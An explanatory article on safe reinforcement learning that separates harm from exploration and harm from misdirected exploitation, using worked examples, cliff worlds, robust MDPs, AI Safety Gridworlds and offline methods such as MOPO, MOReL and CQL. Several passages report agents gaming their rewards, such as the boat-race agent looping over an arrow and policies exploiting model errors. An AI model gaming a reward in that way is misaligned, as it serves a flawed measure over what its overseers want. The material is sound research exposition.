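# Harm from Exploration and Harm from Misdirected Exploitation in Safe Reinforcement Learning

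## Exploration, exploitation and the two kinds of harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Researchers have used it to play board and video games, fly model helicopters and train language models. Much of the learning is trial and error, and some errors do damage. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that tries to limit that damage. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) defined it as learning to maximize reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, in use, or both.

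An agent can cause harm in two ways. It may act confidently on a wrong model of its environment, or it may try an unfamiliar action to find out what happens. The two can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. The usual way to correct a wrong model is to gather more data, which means trying unfamiliar actions.

### Agents, rewards and models

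The program or robot that acts is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a grid or a patient's latest test results. It picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a function that gives the rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

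What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards from now on. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is then worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 today, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent slightly prefers the quicker route. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues at each step, so γ = 0.95 suits an agent that expects about 20 more steps. The choice of γ matters for safety because an agent with a low γ gives little weight to permanently losing everything it could have earned later.

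Since outcomes usually involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. This average can be high even when one of the possible outcomes is a rare disaster.

If the designer knew all the probabilities and rewards, a computer could in principle work out the best policy without any trial and error. Usually nobody knows them, so the agent has to form beliefs from data. These beliefs are its "model", which covers both how the world responds to actions and what people want, as far as the rewards express it. In what Murphy calls model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns both and then plans with them. Either can be wrong. A warehouse robot may have learned that a wet floor grips like a dry one, which is a mistake about the world, or that only speed counts, which is a mistake about what its owners want.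 Murphy illustrates the second mistake with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine rewarded for making paperclips that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because its user forgot to rule that out.

Model-free agents store no explicit model of the world. They learn only a value for each action in each state, which is the return they expect if they take that action and carry on from there. This value combines both kinds of belief into one number, so an error in either kind can make it wrong. In the broad sense of the word, these agents also have a model.

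### Exploring and exploiting

An agent exploits when it takes the action it currently believes is best, and explores when it takes an action that looks worse in order to gain information. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) treats exploration as an investment, in which the agent accepts an expected loss now so that it can make better choices later. An agent that never explores can keep taking a mediocre action indefinitely because it tried that one first.

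The simplest way to explore is to act at random occasionally. An "ε-greedy" agent usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks any action at random. Murphy tabulates an example with two actions and ε = 0.1, in which the agent chooses the worse-looking action 5% of the time, whether its estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration, which makes an action more likely the higher its estimated reward, behaves more sensibly. At one common setting, it chooses the worse-looking action 45% of the time when the estimates are close and almost never when they are far apart. Other agents use a form of optimism, adding an exploration bonus that makes actions they have seldom tried look more rewarding.

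None of these rules accounts for danger. García and Fernández called most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions" and noted that an ε-greedy policy may constantly crash a helicopter. Boltzmann exploration tends to avoid actions with poor past results, but it has no results for actions it hasn't tried. More elaborate exploration could be worse. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an agent that follows one exploratory plan for a long time may do more harm than one that acts at random, because following a bad plan consistently takes it further than random actions do. They also thought that a little prior knowledge should help a lot. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

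### Telling the two harms apart

An agent can cause harm through exploration, when it takes a harmful action in order to learn, or through misdirected exploitation, when it takes a harmful action because a wrong model makes that action look best. Amodei and colleagues illustrate both with an imaginary cleaning robot. The harm comes from exploration if the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways of mopping. It comes from misdirected exploitation if the robot learns on factory floors that harsh chemicals clean well, then uses them in an office and does a lot of damage.

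A working test, proposed here and not taken from the literature, is whether the agent would have taken the action even if information had no value to it, meaning that it could not use anything it observed to choose better later. If it would have, the harm comes from exploitation; otherwise, it comes from exploration. The factory-trained robot would still have reached for the chemicals on its last day of service, so that harm comes from exploitation. It would not have gone near the outlet that day, so that harm comes from exploration.

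The test needs some care with agents that do not reason about information. An ε-greedy agent acts at random because its designer built it that way, so the test applies to the designer, who would set ε to zero if there were nothing to learn. If an agent has an exploration bonus, one can remove the bonus and see whether the choice changes. If it does, the agent was exploring. If the agent still picks the untried action, it has overestimated that action's value, and the harm is misdirected exploitation even though the action was new. When an agent has no separate bonus or random component to remove, the answer may be a matter of judgement.

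### A machine with three settings

Suppose an agent has 100 runs on a machine, with no discounting. It knows that setting A gives a reward of 1 per run, so staying on A gives a total reward of 100.

The agent's model predicts that setting B will yield an average of 1.5 per run, but the true average is −2. The agent therefore chooses B, expecting a total of 150 over 100 runs. If nothing corrects it, it ends up with about −200, which is 300 worse than if it had left the machine on A. This is misdirected exploitation because the agent doesn't choose B to gain information. It would choose B even with only one run left, when it could no longer use anything it learned.

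Whether the mistake gets corrected depends on what the agent is wrong about. If it is wrong about how the machine behaves, but sees the true payments and keeps learning, it soon corrects the mistake. For example, if every run of B pays exactly −2 and the agent revises its estimate after the first, it goes back to A and finishes with 97. An agent whose designers froze its policy before deployment can't correct itself this way. A mistake about what people want is even harder to correct. Suppose B works fast and the machine's meter records 1.5 a run, but B also ruins material, a loss that the meter doesn't measure and that brings the true value down to −2. Every run then confirms the agent's prediction, and more experience only makes it more confident. Amodei and colleagues described this kind of case when they wrote of objectives that lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and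 infinite data".

Setting C is untried, and here the agent's beliefs are correct. There is a 10% chance that C pays 3 on every run, an 85% chance that it pays 0.8 on every run, and a 5% chance that it destroys the machine at once, after which nothing pays anything. One trial settles which. On average C pays 0.98 a run, a little less than A, and an agent that had to commit to C for all 100 runs would expect 98. But the agent need not commit. It can try C once and then keep to whichever setting is better:

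| What C turns out to do | Chance | Total over 100 runs | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 3 a run | 10% | 300 | 30.00 |
| Pays 0.8 a run | 85% | 0.8 + 99 = 99.8 | 84.83 |
| Destroys the machine | 5% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Average | | | 114.83 |

The trial is worth about 114.8, compared with 100 for A. The gain of 14.8 consists of a loss of 0.02 on the first run, a loss of 4.95 from the chance of forfeiting the other 99 runs, and a gain of 19.8 from the chance of earning 2 extra on each of them. If the agent could not act on what it learns and had to go back to A whatever C pays, the trial would be worth only 95. The agent therefore chooses C only for the information, and one time in twenty the trial destroys the machine, which is harm from exploration. The destroyed machine is a trap, a state from which no later action can recover the lost value.

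The agent that chose B made a mistake that a more accurate model would have prevented. The agent that chose C made a good bet, even on the occasion when the machine blew up. It already had the odds right, and could have learned more only from a source other than the machine, such as a manual.

An agent need not be unusually curious to make this bet. With only two runs left, trying C is worth 2.13, compared with 2 for not trying it. If the runs continue forever, trying C is better for any discount factor above about 0.12. If we move probability from the 0.8 outcome to destruction, trying C remains worthwhile until the chance of destruction reaches nearly 20%. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and three settings to choose from has about a 97% chance of trying C at least once in 100 runs, regardless of the chance of an explosion.

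The calculation also counts a destroyed machine only as lost pay. If replacing the machine costs more than about 297, or if the explosion injures somebody and the machine's owner values the injury above that figure, the trial is no longer worth running. An agent whose rewards omit this cost will run it anyway. This is still exploration under the test, but a wrong model of what people want has helped to cause it, and real accidents may often have both causes.

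A pessimistic agent avoids both harms by judging each action by a low estimate of its value, which is lower the less data it has. It has little data on B, so it lowers the estimate of 1.5, and if the result is below 1 it stays with A. It judges C by the possible explosion, so it again stays with A. It collects 100 but forgoes the average gain of 14.8 from C, and in the one case in ten where C would have yielded 3 a run, it forgoes 200. The protection against B works only if the agent can tell that its data on B are thin. After ten thousand readings from the faulty meter, its low estimate will be close to 1.5 and it will choose B.

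Both failures occur in practice when an agent learns first from stored data and then continues learning live. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that overrate actions unlike those in the stored data, and agents so conservative that they do well near the old data but fail to explore new actions. It traces both to distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those it now meets. In its method, a learner can propose any action, and a separate guardian replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one before it is carried out. On 26 Atari video games, with 100,000 steps of play in each, the method scored 45% higher than earlier methods that combine stored and live data. It relies on a rule, written in advance, specifying which actions are permitted in which states. For the machine above, someone would have had to know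 that C was dangerous before the agent tried it. A guardian that bars C also gives up the same 14.8 as the pessimist.

### How researchers have divided the subject

García and Fernández sorted the methods of their day by what each one changes. One branch changes what the agent optimises. Instead of the expected return, the agent may maximise the worst outcome, as in the cliff worlds of the next section. It may maximise the return minus a penalty for risk, where risk means the variance of the return or the probability of ending in an error state. Or it may maximise the return under a constraint that limits a cost counted separately from reward.

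The other branch keeps the same objective but changes how the agent explores. Some methods give the agent outside knowledge through earlier examples that provide a head start, demonstrations, or a teacher who helps when asked or steps in unasked. Others use a measure of risk to guide exploration. García and Fernández argued that in high-risk environments an agent cannot avoid every bad state without outside knowledge, because an agent exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label it as bad, and it may be unable to recover from the visit. Setting C is a small example of this problem.

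Changing the objective corresponds only roughly to preventing misdirected exploitation, and changing exploration corresponds only roughly to preventing harm from exploration. Part of the reason, as the survey notes, is that the exploration branch includes the other one, since an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. For example, the pessimist at the machine stopped choosing C because its way of scoring the settings had changed, even though its way of exploring had not.

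The survey's own categories also do not separate the two harms. García and Fernández place wrong learned models under the changed objective, which fits misdirected exploitation, and warn that planning on a model learned from scarce or noisy data as if it were correct can be fatal in physical systems. But the same branch contains a method by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel that guards against harm from exploration by confining the agent to policies from which it can, with a chosen probability, return to where it started. García and Fernández put the method there because they counted it as a constraint, and they admitted that constraints were a borderline case, since the agent still maximises the ordinary return. Another method in that branch, by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki, penalises the probability of reaching an error state, but the agent learns this probability by reaching error states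 repeatedly, so the method reduces later harm by allowing harm during exploration.

Learning from demonstrations shows the opposite mismatch. The survey classifies it under exploration, and it does spare the agent much dangerous experimentation. But the resulting policy is built on a teacher's examples and may be wrong in any situation the teacher never showed, so the remaining danger is misdirected exploitation.

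Even so, *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) still sorts the field into these two branches. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) restates them and reports that the constrained objective has become the prevalent one. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead separates domain risks, policy risks and exploration risks, and describes exploration risks as the only kind that changes over time, since enough knowledge can eliminate them. That is right about the machine once somebody knows what C does, but it is less helpful if the agent can find out only by running C. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) formalizes this problem in a theorem.

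Amodei and colleagues divided accidents by where the design went wrong. In the first group, the designer wrote down the wrong objective. In the second, the designer has the right objective but can only occasionally check the agent against it, and the agent extrapolates badly from those checks. In the third, the agent has the right objective and would behave well if its beliefs were perfect, but it decides using too little data, badly chosen data or too simple a model. This third group includes both safe exploration and robustness to distribution shift. Misdirected exploitation therefore occurs in all three groups, while harm from exploration is in the third, together with the misdirected exploitation that distribution shift causes. The cleaning robot, which has never seen a pet, may wash the office dog with soap because it mistakes the dog for something dirty or because it wants to find out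 what happens. *Concrete Problems* would put both accidents in the third group, but the test based on the value of information would separate them.

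## Cliff worlds: learning for the worst case

An agent that maximises expected return will accept a small risk of disaster in exchange for a small gain. Some of the earliest work on safe reinforcement learning tried to change that goal. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging a policy by the worst return it could produce, however unlikely, a rule known as the worst-case or minimax criterion.

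### Heger's example and rule

Heger illustrated the difference with three states and two policies, π and μ. García and Fernández reproduce the figures:

| Policy | Expected return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

The term 2γ is the same throughout, so it does not affect the choice. An agent that maximises expected return picks π because it is better by 1 on average, although π can turn out 266 worse than μ. Under the worst-case criterion the agent picks μ. This lowers its expected return by only 1, so the example is favourable to Heger's proposal.

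Heger also showed how an agent could learn such a policy by trial and error. The starting point was Q-learning, a standard model-free method that stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every step it updates that value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and the max picks the best action a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves towards the latest result. Over many visits the value settles near the average. Heger's version, called Q̂-learning, replaces the averaging with a minimum:

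Q̂(s, a) ← min { Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) }

The first entry in the braces is the value stored so far, and the second is the return estimated from the latest step. The agent keeps the smaller of the two, so a stored value can fall but never rise. The update keeps the max over next actions because the agent can choose its next action well. The min accounts for chance, which the agent doesn't control.

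Suppose an action yields 10 on 99 tries out of 100 and −100 on the other. Q-learning ends up valuing it at about 8.9. Q̂-learning values it at 10 until the first disaster and at −100 for ever after. In lecture slides titled *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Tosatto (2018) points out that the rule needs no learning rate but does need optimistic starting values, since a value that starts too low can never recover. (Heger wrote the rule for costs, so the max and min trade places in the original. *SQT* (2024) prints that form and labels the inner min "pessimistic", but with costs the inner min is the agent's best choice, and the pessimism comes from the outer max.)

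The optimistic start matters for safety because an untried action keeps its high starting value. An agent that always takes the best-looking action will eventually try it, and will learn about the −100 only by receiving it. At the machine with three settings, this agent would soon have run setting C. Under Heger's rule, the agent is pessimistic about luck but, unlike the pessimist at the machine, optimistic about actions it hasn't tried.

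### Gaskett's cliff

In 2003 Chris Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a cliff world, a grid where the agent must walk from a start square to a goal without going over a cliff. Moves had random outcomes, and the agent always took the action with the highest stored value. It learned to jump off the cliff from the start square. Gaskett concluded that such extreme pessimism can do more harm than good.

In Tosatto's classroom version of the cliff, the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. If any move may slip towards the edge, the worst case of every route is a run of slips that ends in a fall. Without discounting, a fall after three steps gives a return of −103 and an immediate jump gives −100, so the jump has the best worst case. The agent doesn't jump to learn anything, so the jump is misdirected exploitation by the test in the previous section. The safety measure caused it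 by giving the agent a goal that nobody had.

In a second condition, the agent sometimes moved at random and settled on a risky path very close to the edge. This is probably because the rule takes the max over actions. When a random move takes the agent over the edge, the value of that move drops, but the square beside the edge is still valued by its best action. Gaskett thought the worst-case criterion suited games against an adversary and little else. Heger had also proposed a milder criterion, which ignores very bad returns if their probability is below a chosen level.

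Gaskett's own remedy mixes the best and the worst next action, with a weight β between 0 and 1:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ ( (1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′) ) − Q(s, a) ]

With β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. At β = 1, Gaskett's rule combines average luck with the worst next action, so it differs from Heger's minimax rule, which combines the worst luck with the best next action, although García and Fernández describe β = 1 as the minimax rule. A moderate β keeps the agent away from places where a bad action is available. Suppose the best action beside the cliff is worth 50 and the worst, stepping off, is worth −100, while one row inland the best is worth 48 and the worst 45. Under ordinary Q-learning the edge scores 50 and the inland square 48, so the agent favors the edge. With β = 0.1 the edge scores 35 and the inland square 47.7, so it favors the inland square.

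The weight is hard to choose because it applies again at every future step. On a ten-step walk, β = 0.5 assumes about a 0.1% chance of never taking the worst action, while β = 0.05 assumes about 60%. That may be why Gaskett found β = 0.5 roughly as pessimistic as Heger's rule, although the agent did reach the goal in some cases. *Balanced Q-learning* (2021) adjusts the weight during learning. It starts with all the weight on the best next action and revises the balance after each step using the latest prediction error.

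Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, interpret the weight as the probability that an attacker takes control at the next step. Their agent can prepare for an attack it has never observed if it knows roughly how likely one is. But it still has to learn which of its own actions would be worst, which it does through ε-greedy exploration. This means it must go over the cliff during learning before it can foresee an attacker forcing it over.

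### Chance and unknown probabilities

If a robot is known to fall from a ledge on 5% of crossings, the risk comes from chance in the world, and more data will not reduce it. If the robot doesn't know whether the figure is 5% or 15%, it also faces model uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Heger's rule addresses chance, while the two harms have more to do with model uncertainty.

Robust Markov decision processes deal with this second kind. Instead of one set of transition probabilities, the designer supplies a set of allowed ones, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst of them. The value V of a state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

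V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

P(s, a) is the set of allowed probability distributions over next states for action a in state s, and the sum is the average value of the next state under one distribution p in that set. The inner minimum finds the p with the lowest average, and the outer maximum then picks the best action given that worst case. Unlike Heger's rule, this one still averages over next states, but it does so under the worst allowed probabilities.

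Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results of ordinary planning carry over if the sets of allowed transition probabilities are "rectangular", meaning roughly that the worst case for one state and action does not limit the worst case for another. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, defined the allowed set by a bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and found that robustness then requires practically no extra computation. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* instead uses past observations to build a confidence region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence.

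Suppose a robot can take a ledge or a detour. Either choice gives an immediate reward of −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The ledge leads to a state worth 100 or to a fall worth −100, and the detour always leads to a state worth 80. Five of 100 earlier ledge crossings ended in a fall, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11% for the probability of falling.

| Choice | Assumed chance of a fall | Value |
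|---|---|---|
| Ledge, best estimate | 5% | −1 + 0.9 × 90 = 80 |
| Ledge, worst allowed | 11% | −1 + 0.9 × 78 = 69.2 |
| Ledge, worst outcome (Heger) | 100% | −1 − 0.9 × 100 = −91 |
| Detour | none | −1 + 0.9 × 80 = 71 |

An ordinary agent takes the ledge and a robust one takes the detour. With 50 falls in 1,000 crossings, the estimated chance of falling would still be 5%, but its upper limit would drop to about 6.5%. The ledge would then be worth about 77 even in the worst allowed case, so the robust agent would take it.

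### Who has already fallen?

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that robust Markov decision processes require transition probabilities to be approximately known in every state, including the failure states that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. An agent learns those probabilities by visiting those states, so limited experience of safe states is not enough. In a cliff world, the estimates would have to come from actual falls, whether 5 or 50.

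The ledge is no better than the detour if the robot falls on 10% of crossings. To rule out a fall rate of 10% at the 95% level, the robot needs 29 crossings without a fall. If the true rate is 5%, it has a 77% chance of falling at least once in 29 crossings.

A designer can answer part of the objection by leaving the allowed set wide wherever data are missing. With no crossings on record, the set includes every possible chance of a fall, so the ledge is worth −91. The robot takes the detour unharmed, but it never learns whether the ledge was safe. This works only because the designer listed a fall among the possible outcomes and gave it a value. Cohen and Hutter worry mainly about failures that nobody has listed, so they drop the fixed list of states and design an agent that can hand decisions to a mentor.

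Recent work on robust reinforcement learning has done more to reduce the data needed than to answer this objection. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is part of the work on agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step. These agents don't discount future rewards, so a permanent loss counts in full however late it comes. The paper describes two earlier methods whose need for data grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. One of them estimates the worst case by repeated random sampling. If the samples come from a simulator, the falls hurt nobody, which is a fair practical answer to Cohen and Hutter for any failure the simulator's builder thought to include. Methods that learn from stored data offer another partial answer by adding pessimism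 where the data are thin, so they no longer need good data on every state and action.

### Separate tests in AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, tests the two harms separately. It presents a suite of grid environments, none larger than 10 by 10 squares, each built around one safety problem. In several of them, including the two described next, the agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 for reaching a goal, and has at most 100 steps. The researchers trained two neural-network agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. They ran each agent from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so the results somewhat overstate how well the agents performed.

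The test of distribution shift is a lava world, where the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge in a fixed layout. In the test, the bridge is one square higher or lower. Rainbow averaged −72.5 in the test and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which scores −100. This is misdirected exploitation, because the agents had almost stopped exploring and were following a policy that had worked before. Leike and colleagues suggest either a policy that senses the lava and reacts to it, or one that keeps as far from it as the training layout allows. A robust Markov decision process could also help, but only if its allowed set included layouts with the bridge in other positions.

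The environment for safe exploration is an island where a robot must reach a goal without entering the water, which would break it. The agent receives its current distance from the nearest water as side information and is supposed to keep that distance above zero even while learning. Both agents ended with a good policy, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning it. Neither could use the distance reading. Rainbow began training with entirely random moves, so at least its early accidents were harm from exploration. The final score doesn't reflect these accidents because the environment resets after each one, whereas a real robot would have broken the first time it entered the water.

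A third environment is relevant to Gaskett's risky path. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, after which it moves at random 90% of the time and struggles to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because its Q-learning update learns the best policy on the assumption that the agent can carry it out, and so doesn't account for the agent's own random moves. Rainbow learned to walk around the flask when it used the Sarsa update instead, which learns the value of what the agent actually does, including its random moves.

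The suite also covers rewards that don't match what people want. In a boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction, and both agents learned to shuttle back and forth over an arrow instead of finishing the lap. Leike and colleagues suggest that such faults deserve higher priority than the lava and island problems, because an agent earns more reward by becoming robust but gains nothing by correcting a faulty reward. The robust Bellman equation doesn't protect against a faulty reward, because it uses the worst-case transition probabilities but takes the reward r as given.

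## Simulated robots trained only on stored data

The robot in the island gridworld stepped into the water more than 100 times because it could learn only by acting. Offline reinforcement learning removes that source of harm. The agent learns a policy from a fixed set of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state, without taking any actions itself. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as "learning to be safe rather than learning safely".

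Collecting the records may have involved some risk, but the agent causes no further accidents while it learns from them. Since it cannot explore, any harm its finished policy does is misdirected exploitation. The mistakes behind that harm are also harder to correct than usual. Unlike the agent that tried setting B on the machine, an offline agent cannot test an action during training, so it can go on overrating that action until somebody puts the finished policy to use.

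Training only on stored data appeals to hospitals, which hold many records and cannot experiment freely on patients. But researchers developed most of the methods on simulated robots, where failures harm no one. The usual test is D4RL, a collection of datasets from 2020. Its best-known tasks involve a running "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each has a "random" dataset from an untrained policy, a "medium" one from a half-trained policy, a "mixed" one containing everything an agent experienced while training to a set level of skill, and a "medium-expert" one that combines half-trained and fully trained behaviour. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

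### Why the best-looking action is often an error

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the agent has one noisy reading of each, with a standard deviation of 1. The readings have no bias, but the highest of the ten is about 1.5 on average, so an agent that picks the action with the highest reading overestimates its value by about that much.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) analyse this kind of example in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* and show that uneven data make it worse. Suppose nine of the actions have 100 readings each, which cuts the noise in their averages to 0.1, while the tenth still has one. Only because it has so little data on the tenth action, the agent now picks it about 44% of the time, and expects about 0.9 when it does.

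These errors add up over many steps. The Q-learning update values an action partly by the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, a practice called bootstrapping, so an overestimate there passes back to the previous state. If every state offers ten actions with the same unit noise, each step adds another 1.5 to the overestimate, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the total approaches 150.

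Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* why offline training makes overestimation even worse. The data can correct value estimates only for actions they contain, but each update uses the estimated value of whatever action the current policy prefers. Because the policy prefers high values, it drifts towards actions that the networks overrate and the data can't correct. A common safeguard is to train several value networks and use the lowest of their estimates. On the medium hopper data, this still overestimated the policy's return by 26 trillion with two networks and by 885,000 with twenty.

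Model-based agents can also go wrong by exploiting errors in their learned model. They learn to predict the next state and then practise in imagined runs, called rollouts, where each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it really falls on 1% of steps but its model leaves falls out, the model predicts a return of 100 when the true return is about 50. A search for the best policy will favour behaviour that the model overrates in this way, which researchers call model exploitation. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) observed this when an agent planned in a learned model with no safeguard. On the hopper, the half-cheetah and the walker, performance in the real simulator rose at first and could then drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement.

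### The same term with opposite signs

An agent can protect itself by taking into account how much data lies behind each estimate. Suppose it estimates action a at 10 from 100 samples and action b at 12 from a single sample, and measures its uncertainty as 5 divided by the square root of the number of samples:

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 10 | 12 |
| Samples | 100 | 1 |
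| Uncertainty term | 0.5 | 5 |
| Pessimistic score (estimate minus term) | 9.5 | 7 |
| Optimistic score (estimate plus term) | 10.5 | 17 |

An agent that ignores uncertainty picks b based on one sample. A pessimistic agent picks a, while an optimistic one favours b even more strongly. Jin and colleagues note that their penalty "simply flips the sign" of the bonus that online agents use to encourage exploration.

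Optimism works online because the agent can check its estimates with more trials. If these bring b's average down to 8, its optimistic score drops below 10.5 at the fifth sample, and the agent goes back to a. The four extra trials do little harm if b is merely mediocre, but even one may do too much if b leads to a trap. Offline, the agent can't run those trials, so an optimistic agent would still choose b at the end of training.

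Pessimism has the opposite drawback. If b's true value is 12, the agent needs five samples before b's pessimistic score passes 9.5, and it has no way to collect the missing four. Subtracting the uncertainty term protects the agent from misdirected exploitation but keeps it from learning more about b, whereas adding the term fixes this by exposing the agent to harm from exploration.

The square root appears because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The penalty must be larger in longer tasks. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) analyses a basic method whose penalty is proportional to H/√n, where H is the number of steps in the task and n is the number of samples for that state and action. A task ten times as long needs a hundred times as many samples to keep the penalty the same.

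### MOPO: a penalty for model uncertainty

A robot whose joints can take any angle never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting samples for each state is impossible. Three methods from 2020 replaced the count in different ways.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first train several neural networks on the stored data. Each network predicts the next state and the reward, along with a standard deviation for the prediction. The agent then practises in short rollouts that start from recorded states, and at every imagined step it receives a reduced reward:

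r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u is the model's estimated error for that state and action, and λ is the weight given to that error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this formula and explains that the model "should not hallucinate profitable transitions in unknown regions".

Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, the penalised return never exceeds the true return. The learned policy's return is then at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the total error the model makes along π's path. The model should be accurate for the behaviour that produced the data, so the agent should do at least about as well as that behaviour.

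The theoretical penalty can be severe. For the walking robot above, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is 0.99 per step, which reduces the imagined return from 100 to 1 when the true return is 50. A penalty of 0.5 per step would give the true return, but nobody could know that from the model alone. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand and set u to the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts, an estimate they admit has no guarantee. This estimate also mixes the model's uncertainty with randomness in the world, so it may penalize the agent even where the model is accurate.

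MOPO can learn useful behavior that goes beyond its data. In one test, the researchers trained a new agent on records of a half-cheetah that had learned to run, and rewarded the agent for jumping as well. The agent scored about 4,017 under the new reward, while the best recorded attempt scored 1,809. The same method without the penalty scored 2,971, and its results varied far more between training runs.

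### MOReL: a halt where the models disagree

Kidambi and colleagues use a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. They train four models from different random starting points and compare their predictions, which should be similar where there is plenty of data and tend to differ elsewhere. If the largest distance between any two predictions for a state and action exceeds a threshold, the imagined run moves to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and collects a large negative reward. The agent then looks for the best policy in this altered world.

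Yu and colleagues suggest that a gradual penalty has an advantage here because an agent can take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. A cut-off ends the run at the first step over the threshold. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper, draws the same contrast and proves a guarantee for a version of MOReL that learns the rewards as well as the movements. The original MOReL analysis assumes the reward function is known, so it offers no protection against a mistaken reward.

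*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the cut-off, ending imagined runs in unfamiliar regions, but with a reward of 0 from then on. This deters an agent only if continuing would earn more than 0. In the cliff world, where every step gives a reward of -1, an agent could prefer to end the run this way, for much the same reason that Gaskett's agent jumped.

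In MOReL's own tests, the return in the altered world never rose much above the return in the real simulator, as the theory predicts. But the results depended heavily on how the data had been collected. The hopper scored 3,642 when trained on records from a half-trained policy and 2,354 when trained on the same number of records from random behaviour. For a four-legged "ant", the corresponding scores were 3,663 and 1,001. Kidambi and colleagues proved that some of this loss is unavoidable, because in the worst case no offline method can make up for missing data about the states the best policy would visit.

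### CQL: lower values for unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, needs no model of the world and no explicit measure of uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues add one term to the usual training of a value network, so that it minimises

α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²

The first part lowers the values of actions the policy is likely to take and raises the values of actions in the data. These effects cancel where the policy and the data agree, and the weight α sets their strength. The second part is ordinary Q-learning, with the latest estimate of the return as the target.

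Suppose actions a and b have targets of 10 and 12, and the data contain a 100 times and b once. The episode ends after either action, and the policy currently picks each half the time. With α = 0.1, the values that minimise the expression are about 10.05 for a and 7.05 for b, so the agent switches to a. These values are close to the pessimistic scores in the table, although the method only compares how often the policy picks each action with how often that action appears in the data.

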